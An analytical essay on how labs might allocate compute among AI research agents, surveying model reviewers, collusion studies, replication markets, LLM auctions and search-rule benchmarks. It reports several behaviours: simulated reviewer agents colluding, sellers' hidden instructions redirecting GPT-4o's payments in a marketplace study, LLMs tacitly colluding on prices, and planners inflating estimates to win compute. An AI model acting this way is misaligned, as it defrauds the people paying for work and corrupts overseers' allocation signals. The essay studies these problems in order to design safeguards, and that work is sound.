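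*FARS* (2026), which describes another automated research system, is more cautious about the same grader. The system's papers averaged 5.00, the highest score in the comparison, and 1.8% of them reached the acceptance threshold of 6. *FARS* warns that these scores can rank systems but don't give a probability of acceptance, and it treats its own human evaluation as stricter and more conservative.

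Good writing is much less likely to sway an expert who already knows the answer. In one test of Co-Scientist, biologists had worked out, but not yet published, how certain mobile pieces of DNA, some of which carry antibiotic resistance, spread among many species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist the question with little background, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis matched their discovery that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts.

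This test covers one question, which the biologists chose. A lab could repeat the test on a larger scale by withholding finished experiments and checking how its reviewers rank the hypotheses that proved correct. Such tests would still favor ideas that experts have already had. An expert with one answer in mind may also undervalue a different answer that is correct.

Laboratory experiments don't have that limitation. Experts picked five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drug candidates for a type of leukemia, and three of the five inhibited cells in the lab. In a second round, one of three drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this leukemia had a clear effect. The experts' judgment contributed to both results. A lab would also have to test some low-ranked candidates to find out how much the ranking contributed.

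### Reviewers who help their allies

A reviewer can also distort a ranking on purpose. In July 2026 the AI conference AAAI reported signs that some reviewers had coordinated which papers they requested so that they could review each other's work. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated such collusion with model agents, because nobody can rerun a real conference with honest reviewers.

The simulated conference had 100 papers and 140 reviewers, 92 of whom were also authors. Some of the authors formed groups of two or three, asked to review each other's papers and scored them generously. With honest reviewers, 28% to 30% of the papers these groups targeted would have gone to at least one ally. Collusion raised this to between 72% and 77%. On a 10-point scale, allies scored the papers about 2 points higher than the same papers' honest reviewers did, which raised the papers' average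 scores by almost 0.9 points.

The effect on the whole conference was small. A separate model had graded every paper in advance, and 23 of that model's top 30 papers were also in the top 30 chosen by honest reviewers. When about half of the authors colluded, the overlap was 22.9. An allocator that funds only one or two proposals could be more vulnerable, because a boost of 0.9 points may decide which strong proposal ranks first.

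Collusion was hard to detect because honest reviewers also request papers close to their own work. One detection method flagged 89 reviewers, including 16 of the 18 colluders. A stricter method flagged about four, of whom about three were colluders.

A lab can avoid this form of collusion by assigning reviewers at random. If a paper's author has two allies among 139 possible reviewers and the lab draws three, the chance of getting at least one ally is about 4%. Random assignment makes reviewers less expert on the papers they get at conferences, but not at a lab whose reviewers are all copies of one model.

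Assigning reviewers at random doesn't help if they all have the same bias. Applicants and reviewers that run on similar models may favor the same kind of text without colluding.

### Mixed panels, narrow questions and known cases

One common proposal is to mix reviewers from different model families so that their errors cancel out. Errors specific to one model do cancel, but shared errors remain. In the earlier model of 100 proposals and one grant, suppose two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.48, as at Agents4Science. About half of the variation in each reviewer's scores is then shared. At best, the shared part reflects only quality, but half of it could instead reflect a shared bias toward polish.

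| Number of reviewers | Winner's quality if they share no bias | Winner's quality if half of what they share is bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.52 |
| Very many | 2.51 | 1.77 |

Three reviewers are clearly better than one, whether or not they share a bias. But even a very large panel with a shared bias does only about as well as a single reviewer without that bias.

LLM-REVal suggests that model reviewers share biases. Reviewers from three companies all favored model-written papers and marked down papers about failures. Choosing a reviewer from a different model family than the applicant didn't help. The applicants were DeepSeek models, and GPT-5.5 gave their papers a larger advantage than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. A mixed panel is still worthwhile because it reduces the effect of one unusually lenient reviewer, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

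Comparing proposals in pairs has a similar limit. It removes differences in strictness but not a preference for polish, and in Kenton and colleagues' experiments the solver learned to manipulate a judge faster when the judge compared answers in pairs. Order can also matter. When Gemini 2.0 Flash made simple comparisons, it tended to favor whichever hypothesis came second. Having the judge simulate a debate almost eliminated this effect and made comparisons between top-ranked hypotheses more accurate.

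Another proposal is to replace the overall verdict with several judges that each answer one narrow question. This works well when the judge can look up the answer. Li, Xiong and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 was 86% accurate at checking papers against a list of requirements but struggled with subtler comparisons. At Agents4Science, an automated search for every cited reference found problems in more than half of the submissions. The model reviewers there also found a paper that gave different values for the same statistic in its text and its table.

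Whether an idea is new is also a narrow question, and the answer depends heavily on what the reviewer can look up. Gottweis and colleagues had a reviewer rate the novelty of ideas taken from published papers, which should have scored low. It gave them an average of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. This was an easy case because the search could find the papers themselves, and an old idea in new words would be harder to catch.

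The models in *BadScientist* could hardly tell whether a paper's results were real, though that question is just as narrow. A fabricated result can be consistent with the rest of the paper, so the judge needs evidence from outside the text, such as logs or a rerun. This gives reviewers that can run code an advantage over those that only read.

A lab can also calibrate reviewers on cases with known outcomes. This corrects differences in strictness, such as the 2.35-point gap between Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4. It doesn't change a single reviewer's ranking of proposals unless the lab also adjusts the reviewer's instructions.

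Bianchi and colleagues refined their reviewers' instructions until the scores matched human scores on past ICLR papers as closely as possible, but Gemini was still off by 2.73 points on the agents' papers. Li, Gu and colleagues also tested their reviewers on human-written papers, and GPT-5.5 correctly predicted 80% of acceptance decisions. That test was easier because half of the papers had clearly high scores and half had clearly low ones. GPT-5.5 later favored papers with invented results.

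Calibration cases should therefore come from the lab's own agents and include projects that looked convincing but failed. The lab could mix these cases, unlabeled, with new proposals and measure how often each reviewer scores a sound project above an unsound one. To distinguish a reviewer with an AUC of 0.6 from one that guesses, the lab would need about 67 sound projects and 67 unsound ones. That total of about 134 is almost as many as the 150 jobs in the ten-week project on neural network design. The lab would also need new cases whenever its agents' writing changed.

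## Evidence from working markets, with people and with model agents

In 1968 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on a shared computer at Harvard. Users bid in an artificial currency, and the price of an hour rose and fell with demand. More important projects received more currency.

Whoever handed out the currency had to judge beforehand how important each project was. The bids then showed only which hours each project's bidders wanted most. *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) likewise proposed auctioning each slice of processor time, with higher bids for more urgent tasks.

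Asking users for their priority would not work because they have a strong incentive to ask for the highest, as *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* points out. Bidding from a limited budget makes them save their high bids for the hours they need most. But a researcher with a hopeless idea and a close deadline will bid as much as one with a good idea and the same deadline.

### The trouble with artificial money

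Interest in pricing computer time soon faded. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, explain that most shared machines had a single owner and cooperative users, so the benefits of pricing didn't justify the complexity. Levinthal (1974), in *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, suggested sorting the users of a research computer at Stanford into a few priority classes as an alternative to a currency. The top class would include only projects central to the machine's purpose, and few enough to keep the load acceptable.

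Artificial currencies also need upkeep. According to Shneidman and colleagues, heavy users run out of money, other users hoard it, and newcomers cause inflation if each one arrives with a starting balance. Research agents are easy to duplicate, so a lab would have to give the currency to their operators or to lines of research rather than to each agent. If every agent received the same balance and ten operators had one agent each, an operator who started ten more would raise their share of the currency from 10% to 55%.

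Users also found it hard to decide how much to bid. They had to reserve time in advance, but a program's needs can vary greatly with its inputs, and few people can say what four hours of processor time are worth a week before a conference deadline.

### Trading mass and power for a mission to Saturn

NASA's Cassini mission to Saturn carried 18 scientific instruments that shared a limited supply of mass, electric power, data rate and money. On a traditional mission, a payload manager holds a reserve and gives some of it to teams that run into trouble. *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* (Matson, 2010) describes how this encourages teams to hide whatever they haven't used and to declare a crisis early, because those that do get the most help. Some argue that a NASA board considers their instrument more important. The manager also needs expert advice, but in about half a dozen cases all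 the world's experts already belonged to the instrument teams.

The Cassini mission gave the whole reserve, a margin of about 15%, to the teams at the start and let them trade. In a simple swap described by NASA (2013), one investigation gives 15 minutes on one orbit to another investigation in return for 25 minutes on the next orbit and 100 kilobits of data storage. In a longer chain, one team might give mass to a second, which pays a third, which supplies power to the first. A broker and a computer program helped arrange these trades. The mission's managers could veto a trade, but nobody could appeal against one afterwards.

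Teams had good reason to sell spare mass and power, which would be worthless after launch. They could also lend money they didn't need that year at interest. They gained nothing by hiding what they had, because there was no central reserve they could ask for more.

Before trading began, the mission promised to fly every instrument that its team delivered on time and within its resources. All 18 flew. It isn't clear how much of this was due to trading, since there was no similar mission without trading to compare it with, and Matson was Cassini's own project scientist. *Optimization of space system development resources* estimates that barter leads to lower cost growth in instrument development than expert judgment does, but this estimate draws on a simulation. *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management* (1994), which describes the exchange built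 for Cassini, reports experiments in which different trading rules produced different results.

The promise that their instruments would fly probably did as much as the trading to remove the teams' incentive to persuade. The mission had already chosen the instruments, so no team had to show that its science was better than another's. The exchange led teams to reveal their requirements, according to NASA, but a team's willingness to pay for a kilogram did not indicate what its instrument would discover.

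*A Market-Based Mechanism for Allocating Space Shuttle Secondary Payload Priority* (Ledyard, Porter and Wessen, published online in 2025) describes a similar market, designed to replace a committee. NASA's internal organizations would bid tokens for lockers, power and crew time on the Space Shuttle. As at Harvard, someone first had to decide how many tokens to give each organization.

### Betting on which findings replicate

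Prices in forecast markets come closer to reflecting whether a claim is true. In a replication market, a contract typically pays $1 if a new study, usually with a larger sample, finds the same effect as the original.

Liu and colleagues describe four early projects, whose traders came from the relevant research communities. The first, in 2015, covered 41 psychology findings, and its prices correctly predicted 29 of the outcomes. The others covered 18 studies in experimental economics, 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 24 more psychology studies. Before trading, participants gave their own probabilities in a survey that offered no reward for accuracy.

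The later Replication Markets project, funded by DARPA, covered 3,000 papers. A second team, repliCATS, made its forecasts through structured group discussion. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, compared both sets of forecasts with 37 replications. Gordon (2019) pooled the results of the earlier projects:

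| Method | Findings checked | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Early markets | 103 | 73% |
| Average of the early surveys | 103 | 66% |
| Replication Markets | 37 | 73% |
| repliCATS group discussion | 37 | 68% |

The early markets correctly predicted only about seven more of the 103 findings than the surveys did. Gordon also compared their Brier scores, which measure the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The markets scored 0.192 and the surveys 0.205, so averaging people's opinions gave more than three quarters of the markets' improvement over always forecasting 50%.

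The two DARPA teams differed by about two findings out of 37, and both had an AUC of 0.76. With so few replications, sampling error alone could move either team's accuracy up or down by about 14 percentage points.

The traders may have relied mostly on information that anyone could find in the papers. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) compared the early markets with simple statistical rules, such as trusting a finding only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect) was below 0.005. These rules did nearly as well as the markets and were much easier to apply to thousands of papers. A lab should therefore test its market against a simple formula before paying for it.

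Trading was also thin. In the first round of Replication Markets, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six per claim. A lab with thousands of agents could produce more trades, but extra trades from copies of one model would add little information.

Researchers have also used market prices to choose which findings to test. In a project published in 2024, social scientists traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The 162 traders knew that researchers would try to replicate the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the rest. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. This is encouraging for an allocator that wants to build on reliable findings, although the traders did not have their own funding at stake.

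Computer forecasters have done worse than people on average. The DARPA program also tried three automated methods, including markets populated by bots, and none was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). In a later public competition, ten teams forecast whether 132 claims would replicate, and none beat the uninformed Brier score of 0.25. The Center for Open Science reports that the best model from each of 15 teams beat that score in the next round. Some of that improvement could be luck, because it counts only each team's best entry.

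The test that settles a contract matters as much as who trades it. In the DARPA program, 91% of papers that shared both data and code gave at least approximately the same result when researchers repeated the analysis. Only 49% of a different sample replicated with new data. If a lab settled its contracts by rerunning an agent's own code, traders would be predicting the result of a much easier test than replication, and a high price would not mean that the finding holds more generally.

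### Language models in a double auction

The replication markets used human traders, and language models may trade differently. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with models in place of people. It used a double auction, as stock exchanges do, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer.

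There were 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each knew only its own limit, which was the most it could pay or the least it could accept. The limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25, so an efficient market would make six trades at about $2.00. The agents played five rounds, and the researchers ran each experiment ten times. The table shows the last round:

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains |
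|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | $0.31 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | $0.56 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | $0.23 | 91% |
| People, 1962 | 6 | $2.03 | $0.07 | Not given |

People converged on the efficient price over the five rounds. GPT-5.4 mini moved toward it more slowly, and the two larger models showed no steady progress. In the fourth round, the GPT-5.4 agents achieved only 36% of the possible gains.

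The GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved their offers one cent at a time and waited for the gap between buyers and sellers to close almost completely. Each round allowed at most 300 turns, which often ran out before that happened. More turns might have led to more trades, but in a compute market the GPUs could sit idle while the agents haggled.

The first offer also had a strong influence. Once one side had made an offer, almost every GPT-5.4 agent on the other side opened at its own limit, giving up all its potential profit, when it could have started at a better price and conceded later.

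The smallest model's success suggests that a lab can't assume better agents will always improve its market. It doesn't show that weaker models make better traders, because Struski and colleagues tested only three models and did not design the experiment to compare sizes. The task was also easier than trading research, since each agent had an exact figure for what the good was worth to it.

### When sellers can write a pitch

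The market in *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) left more room for persuasion. Twenty-five agents based on five inexpensive models bought and sold work such as data analysis and document editing. Each seller submitted a sealed bid with a price and a free-text proposal, and the buyer chose a seller based on price, proposal and reputation.

After receiving the work, the buyer had to pay half the agreed price and could choose how much of the rest to pay. It inspected the work but did not see the work's benchmark score. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and copied the richest.

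In the market, the value of the work minus its computing cost was 1.58 times as high per completed task as when the agents did their own tasks. This figure could somewhat overstate the market's benefit, because buyers could reject every bid and some tasks had to wait until a higher reward attracted a seller.

Buyers could recognize excellent work and obvious failures, but they had trouble judging the work in between. For tasks that scored above 0 but below 0.5 out of 1, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Buyers also underpaid for 14% of the adequate work. Many research results are neither clear successes nor clear failures, so buyers in a compute market could have the same difficulty even after the experiments finish. The study did not measure how much a proposal's wording influenced the buyer's choice.

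Several plausible improvements to the market had disappointing results. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce payment problems. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, they traded mostly within their own family, and quality did not improve as hoped. Replacing agents six times as fast lowered both work quality and agents' wealth. A lab that quickly shuts down agents that lose money may therefore get worse research.

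Bias toward first offers was a more serious problem in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave sellers 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. A lab can reduce this bias by collecting all the proposals by a deadline and shuffling them.

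The Microsoft researchers also had some sellers invent credentials, fake their popularity or hide instructions to the buyer in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attacks, but hidden instructions redirected GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest sellers. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but a market directly rewards sellers for finding whatever weaknesses remain.

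Central rules may work better than letting agents negotiate freely. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation with rules that match participants according to the preferences they report, such as those used for school admissions. The rules generally produced more efficient and more stable matches. The models also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people did under comparable rules. However, these models had not been trained to win. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the prosecutors became much less honest once training rewarded them for persuasion.

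### Paying for a correct final answer

Markets among models work best when someone can quickly check the final product. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents bought an unfinished task, improved it and sold it to the next agent. The agent that finished the task received a reward if the answer was correct. Earlier agents earned money only if later ones bought their work.

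One experiment used questions whose answers lay in four separate collections of documents, such as news articles and medical journals. Agents competed to search each collection, and a final agent wrote the answer. All of them used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The market answered 73.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for the small model alone and 78.8% for the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. It achieved 82% of the larger model's improvement over the small model, at about a tenth of the cost.

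Each agent had a small neural network that learned what to bid from the agent's past profits and losses. The language models did not set their own bids because such models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly. The learning method made a large difference. With another common method, the market's accuracy was only 40.0%, worse than the small model alone.

The market also did better on some tasks than on others. On competition mathematics, it was correct 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.6% when a prompted model decided how much more work to do. On questions that required facts from two paragraphs, it was only about as accurate as the small model working alone (85.0% compared with 84.8%) and cost about eight times as much. But each of the market's search agents could see only one paragraph, so the market faced a harder version of the task.

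A simulated translation market needed competition among buyers to work. When some steps had only one possible buyer, that buyer bid almost nothing, so the agents before it could no longer cover their costs and went bankrupt. Still earlier agents then lost their buyers, and eventually the whole chain collapsed. With four competitors at each step, every bidding method succeeded. A specialized research result may interest only one other agent, so a similar market for research could fail to reward useful preliminary work.

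An agent in this market is paid according to what the next buyer expects its work to be worth. Buyers learn to bid accurately because they work through many tasks and soon find out whether each final answer was correct. If the final check took months, an agent could sell a convincing but wrong result and keep the money, and the buyer might never learn which agent caused the loss.

### Prices can rise without an agreement

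Competing sellers can still end up charging more than the competitive price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for rival firms. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. This is called tacit collusion because the firms never make an explicit agreement. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions affected how high the prices went.

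Research agents could do something similar if they sold experiments or reviews to each other, or if they all kept their bids for GPU time low. A lab that used the bids to decide whether to buy more GPUs would then underestimate demand.

Collusion is hard to detect because models may miss the competitive price for other reasons. The GPT-5.4 mini agents in the double auction still traded 6.5% above the competitive price in the last round, while the GPT-5.4 agents traded 9% below it. Struski and colleagues therefore warn against treating high prices, or a series of one-cent price cuts, as proof of collusion. A lab would first need to know how its agents trade when they cannot coordinate. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding in their market for future work.

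### Buying work before anyone knows its quality

Funding research is harder than these tasks because the allocator must usually commit resources before anyone knows the quality of the work. Cassini's teams knew what they would get when they traded for a watt of power, and the bidders in Gemp and colleagues' market soon learned whether an answer was correct. Even the replication traders could read a finished study, including its sample size and p-value, which an untried proposal doesn't have.

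If a market were as accurate on proposals as the replication markets were on findings, most of the proposals it approved would still be bad if good ones were rare. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals were good and the market was 73% accurate on both good and bad ones. Only 23% of the proposals it approved would be good, not much better than the 18% for a model reviewer with 66% accuracy. About half of published findings replicate, but the share of good ideas among an agent's first hundred proposals could be much lower.

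None of these experiments had research agents bet on their own untried projects and then checked the results independently. The evidence is stronger for two narrower uses. A lab could run markets on whether finished results will hold up on new data, and use the prices to choose which results to build on or check first. It could also copy Cassini by choosing lines of research without a market, guaranteeing each one a budget, and letting the agents trade GPU hours, memory and places in the queue. The trades would then determine which agents get GPUs at a given time, without agents having to convince anyone that their ideas are right.

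## Benchmarks of allocation rules under a fixed budget

Benchmarks for research agents can test allocation rules on untried work. Researchers keep the agent, the tasks and the budget the same, change the rule that picks what to run next, and compare the final scores. The agents in these tests gain nothing from having a particular proposal chosen, so the results measure how well a rule finds good work when no agent is trying to exploit it.

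### How PrimeScientist spends its budget

PrimeScientist, the system of Yu and colleagues, uses the tree search that raises each branch's average result to a power. It consists of a planner, which writes research plans, and a coding agent, which carries them out. In the main tests both ran on GPT-5 and shared 1.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The search works like this:

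1. The planner writes a first plan, the coding agent carries it out, and the benchmark scores the result, usually from 0 to 1.
2. The planner reads the result and writes up to three alternative plans, each with its own estimate of how promising it is. These plans become branches of a tree.
3. Each branch has a value, which is the average score of the plans tested in it so far.
4. To choose the next step, the search starts at the first plan and picks a branch at random, with better branches more likely. It repeats this at every fork. If it arrives at an untested plan, the coding agent runs it. If it arrives at a tested plan with no offshoots, the planner writes some.
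5. If a new plan scores more than 0.05 below the value of its parent's branch, the search drops it.

One task was to explain why separately trained neural networks learn to classify the same images first. The score measured agreement with a published study's findings, and the first plan scored 0.689. The planner then proposed one set of experiments with wrong labels and another with different network designs. The search extended both sets, and an experiment in the second that scrambled the structure of the images scored 0.857. The search never ran a third idea, a comparison of training settings.

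As the budget runs down, the exponent on each branch's value rises from 1 to 10. With two branches worth 0.6 and 0.5, the chances are:

| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of picking the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 55% |
| Half | 2 | 59% |
| A fifth | 5 | 71% |
| A tenth or less | 10 | 86% |

An early result can guide many later choices, so the search spreads its attempts widely at first. Near the end, little budget is left to act on new information, so the search mostly develops what already works.

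The rule is sensitive to the scale of the scores. If two branches score 0.96 and 0.95, the better one gets only 53% of the picks even at an exponent of ten. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using each program's rank in place of its score. At one setting of its rule, the better of two programs gets two thirds of the picks whatever the gap between their scores. Ranking also limits the benefit of an inflated score, because the most it can do is move a program to first place.

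### Similar scores from fewer attempts

Yu and colleagues compared PrimeScientist with Karpathy's AutoResearch, a loop that keeps improving a single line of work. An attempt is one complete cycle of coding, experiments and analysis.

| Benchmark | PrimeScientist's score | AutoResearch's score | PrimeScientist's attempts | AutoResearch's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE-Bench, 12 AI research questions | 0.774 | 0.702 | 13.3 | 27.0 |
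| AutoLab, 8 programming tasks | 0.482 | 0.443 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| AutoLab, 6 tasks, smaller model, three searches each | 0.436 | 0.436 | 21.6 | 28.4 |

The first two rows come from a single search per task, and PrimeScientist's lead in scores looks fragile. On FIRE-Bench, it did better on six questions and worse on four. Its whole lead on AutoLab comes from one task in which AutoResearch scored zero, and the averages on the other seven tasks were 0.505 and 0.506. When the researchers repeated the searches with GPT-5-mini, the scores were equal.

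The reduction in attempts is more consistent. With GPT-5, PrimeScientist needed fewer attempts on 23 of 24 tasks, including four machine learning competitions, of which each system won two.

It isn't clear how much GPU time this would save a lab, because the budget counted only tokens and attempts can differ greatly in how much computation they use. Planning also took 38% of PrimeScientist's tokens in one breakdown, which left fewer for experiments. A lab short of GPUs would want to know which system does better with the same number of attempts. Yu and colleagues tested this on six tasks but report figures only for the three where PrimeScientist did better, by 0.005 to 0.032.

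Planning can also use more tokens than it is worth. On a database task with a budget of 250,000 tokens, PrimeScientist scored 0.42 and AutoResearch 0.52. With a million tokens, PrimeScientist scored higher, 0.57 to 0.54. One round of planning takes between 100,000 and 300,000 tokens, which can use up the smaller budget before the system has tested an alternative.

### Changing only the rule

PrimeScientist and AutoResearch differ in more than their allocation rules, so Yu and colleagues isolated the effect of the rule by keeping PrimeScientist's planner, coding agent and tree and changing only how the search picks a branch. UCT applies the upper-confidence-bound rule at each fork of a tree.

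| Rule | GPT-5, eight tasks | GPT-5-mini, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent rises as the budget runs down | 0.598 | 0.537 |
| Always the best branch | 0.563 | Not tested |
| Exponent fixed at 10 | Not tested | 0.507 |
| UCT | 0.551 | Not tested |
| Random branch | 0.546 | 0.502 |
| Exponent fixed at 3 | Not tested | 0.452 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average with both models. Its advantage over UCT is the most convincing result, since it beat UCT on seven of the eight tasks and tied on the other. UCT probably did poorly because there were so few attempts. If a branch has had three of ten attempts, its standard bonus is about 1.24, which exceeds any possible difference between scores on a 0-to-1 scale. UCT therefore spreads its attempts almost evenly, which would explain why it did little better than random choice.

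The adaptive rule's advantage over random choice is less certain. It averages 0.052, about 1.9 standard errors across the eight tasks, and random choice scored higher on two of them. The results for fixed exponents also suggest a lot of noise. An exponent of 3 falls between choosing at random and nearly always choosing the best branch, yet it scored about 0.05 lower than either, an unexplained gap about as large as the adaptive rule's advantage over random choice.

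In earlier tests of a Meta research agent, more elaborate search rules did not significantly outperform always improving the best program, according to Hambardzumyan and colleagues. They add that noisy scoring confounded that result.

How widely an agent explores may matter as much as the allocation formula. *FML-bench* (2025) compared several agents running on the same language model and found that agents exploring more diverse approaches tended to do better. But the agents also differed in other ways, and when the researchers varied the model instead of the agent, diversity didn't determine the results. Yu and colleagues describe a later rule from the same benchmark that instead starts by refining one approach and branches out only when progress stalls.

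### How an optimistic estimate attracts compute

The planner's own estimate helps to decide whether an untested plan gets a run. If the parent's branch is worth $Q$, the planner's estimate is $P$ and the exponent is $\alpha$, the plan's weight is

$$w=\left(Q\sqrt{P}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Raising the estimate from 0.25 to 1 doubles the weight when the exponent is 1 and multiplies it by 1,024 when the exponent is 10.

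Suppose a first plan scored 0.5 and one of its offshoots scored 0.6, so the branch is worth 0.55. A second offshoot is untested. The search chooses between the two offshoots with these probabilities:

| Estimate for the untested plan | Chance of a run with the full budget left | Chance with a tenth left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 48% | 30% |

Exaggeration therefore pays most at the end of the budget, when the lab has the least compute left to recover from a bad choice.

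The design does contain some protection. The estimate can't exceed 1, so an untested plan never outweighs a tested one that beat the average of their parent's branch. Once the coding agent has run the plan, its score replaces the estimate. If the score is far below the branch's value, the search drops the plan, so an exaggerated estimate usually gains only one attempt. (On FIRE-Bench it gains two, because the system runs every plan twice and keeps the higher score.)

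However, dropped plans don't count toward a branch's average, so a branch keeps its value no matter how many of its plans fail badly, and the planner can keep adding new ones with high estimates. If the average included the failures, repeated exaggeration would reduce the branch's later compute.

PrimeScientist has a single planner with no rivals. The planner's instructions call for an "estimate" between 0 and 1 but don't define what the number measures. If competing agents wrote these estimates, each would have a reason to write 1 every time. A lab could have a separate model write the estimates, or adjust each agent's estimates based on how accurate its earlier ones were. It could also reward accuracy with a scoring rule, but the rewards would have to be worth more to an agent than an extra run.

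### Choosing one program out of fifteen

Foster and colleagues at Meta used a separate judge, which they call a research preference model, to choose which programs to run. The agent in their tests, AIRA-dojo, repeatedly modifies its best program so far. Normally it writes one new version and runs it. In the tests, it wrote 15 versions at each step, and the judge used a knockout tournament to choose which one to run.

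The judge was a language model without extra training. It read both plans, both programs, and earlier programs from the same search with their scores. Foster and colleagues asked it which program was more promising because they had found that language models predicted scores unreliably.

A second version of the judge could also run pilot experiments before deciding. It had a copy of the agent's environment, including a GPU, and about five minutes to use it. The pilots counted toward the agent's 24 hours of GPU time per task.

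Each method attempted 20 machine learning tasks ten times. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst score of any agent and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose among 15 programs | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Judge reads the plans and code | 0.711 |
| Judge also runs pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Run all 15 and keep the best on validation data | 0.748 |

The last row is an upper bound, not a practical method, because the researchers counted only the winning program's running time. The judge that only read achieved 42% of the possible improvement over random choice, and the one with pilots achieved 70%. Both took about 15 hours to reach the random method's final score. The table leaves out the judge's reading time, but including it would lower the reading judge's score only to 0.708.

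The improvement is modest compared with the variation between runs. A randomly chosen run with either judge beat a randomly chosen run without one 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals only just excluded 50%.

A judge can be useful even if it usually misses the best program. In a knockout with 15 entrants, the best program usually has to win four times. If the judge were right in 65% of comparisons, the best program would win the knockout about 18% of the time, compared with 7% for a random pick. If the judge were right in 79% of comparisons, that chance would rise to about 39%. These figures assume that every comparison is equally hard, but the judge is probably more accurate in comparisons that include the best program.

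The agent could not influence these scores by how it reported its results. Foster and colleagues used a scoring method from *AIRA2*, in which the system holds back part of the labeled data, tests each program in a separate environment and shows the agent only the score. The scores seem to have been reliable, since choosing programs by the hidden test score would have raised the ceiling only from 0.748 to 0.759.

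### What five minutes of experiments adds

A separate test of the judges gives stronger evidence for pilots. Foster and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of programs from old searches and asked which program had led to the better final result, counting later improvements to the program. They left out pairs with nearly equal scores.

| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, reading only | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 67.4% |
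| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading only | 67.4% |
| Majority vote of the three | 68.0% |
| A fourth call that weighs the three arguments | 69.4% |
| GPT-5 with 5 minutes of pilots | 78.5% |
| GPT-5 with 30 minutes of pilots | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 with 4 hours of pilots | 84.0% |

Five minutes of experiments added about 14 percentage points to GPT-5's accuracy, while combining three models added at most 2 points to the accuracy of the best one. Almost four more hours of pilots added less than 6 points. A lab should therefore probably give many proposals a short pilot before it gives any of them a long one, at least when a few minutes of training are informative.

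The pilots worked best on the full dataset, even in a short run. They worked less well when the judge removed parts of the training method that the program depended on, and they were much less accurate without a GPU. The judge tended to stop too early, and its choices improved when the researchers told it that it had 45 minutes instead of five.

These pilots are a better safeguard than pilots research agents design for themselves. The judge chooses the test and applies it to both programs, so neither proposer can pick a weak baseline or an easy threshold. A proposer could still favor methods that look good in the first five minutes. Foster and colleagues did not train the agent to win the judge's approval, so nobody knows how much of the accuracy would remain if they had.

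The judges' written reasons also helped predict whether their verdicts were right. Among judges that only read, verdicts that cited results from earlier experiments were right 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.4% for those that didn't. Verdicts that discussed the design of the neural network were right slightly less often than those that left it out (64.7% and 67.3%). Accuracy reached 81.2% when the judge cited at least five different earlier scores. The higher accuracy may be partly because some pairs are easier and have more relevant evidence, but an allocator could still ask for a pilot whenever a verdict cites no measured results.

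### Judging work from its description

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, ran a larger test of judges that can't execute code. They collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks and formed 18,438 pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. A rule that always chose the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

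Running both programs and choosing the one with the higher validation score was right only 72.2% of the time. So DeepSeek took seconds and gave about half the improvement over guessing that hours of execution gave. An allocator also needs held-out tests, since the program with the higher validation score often does worse on new data.

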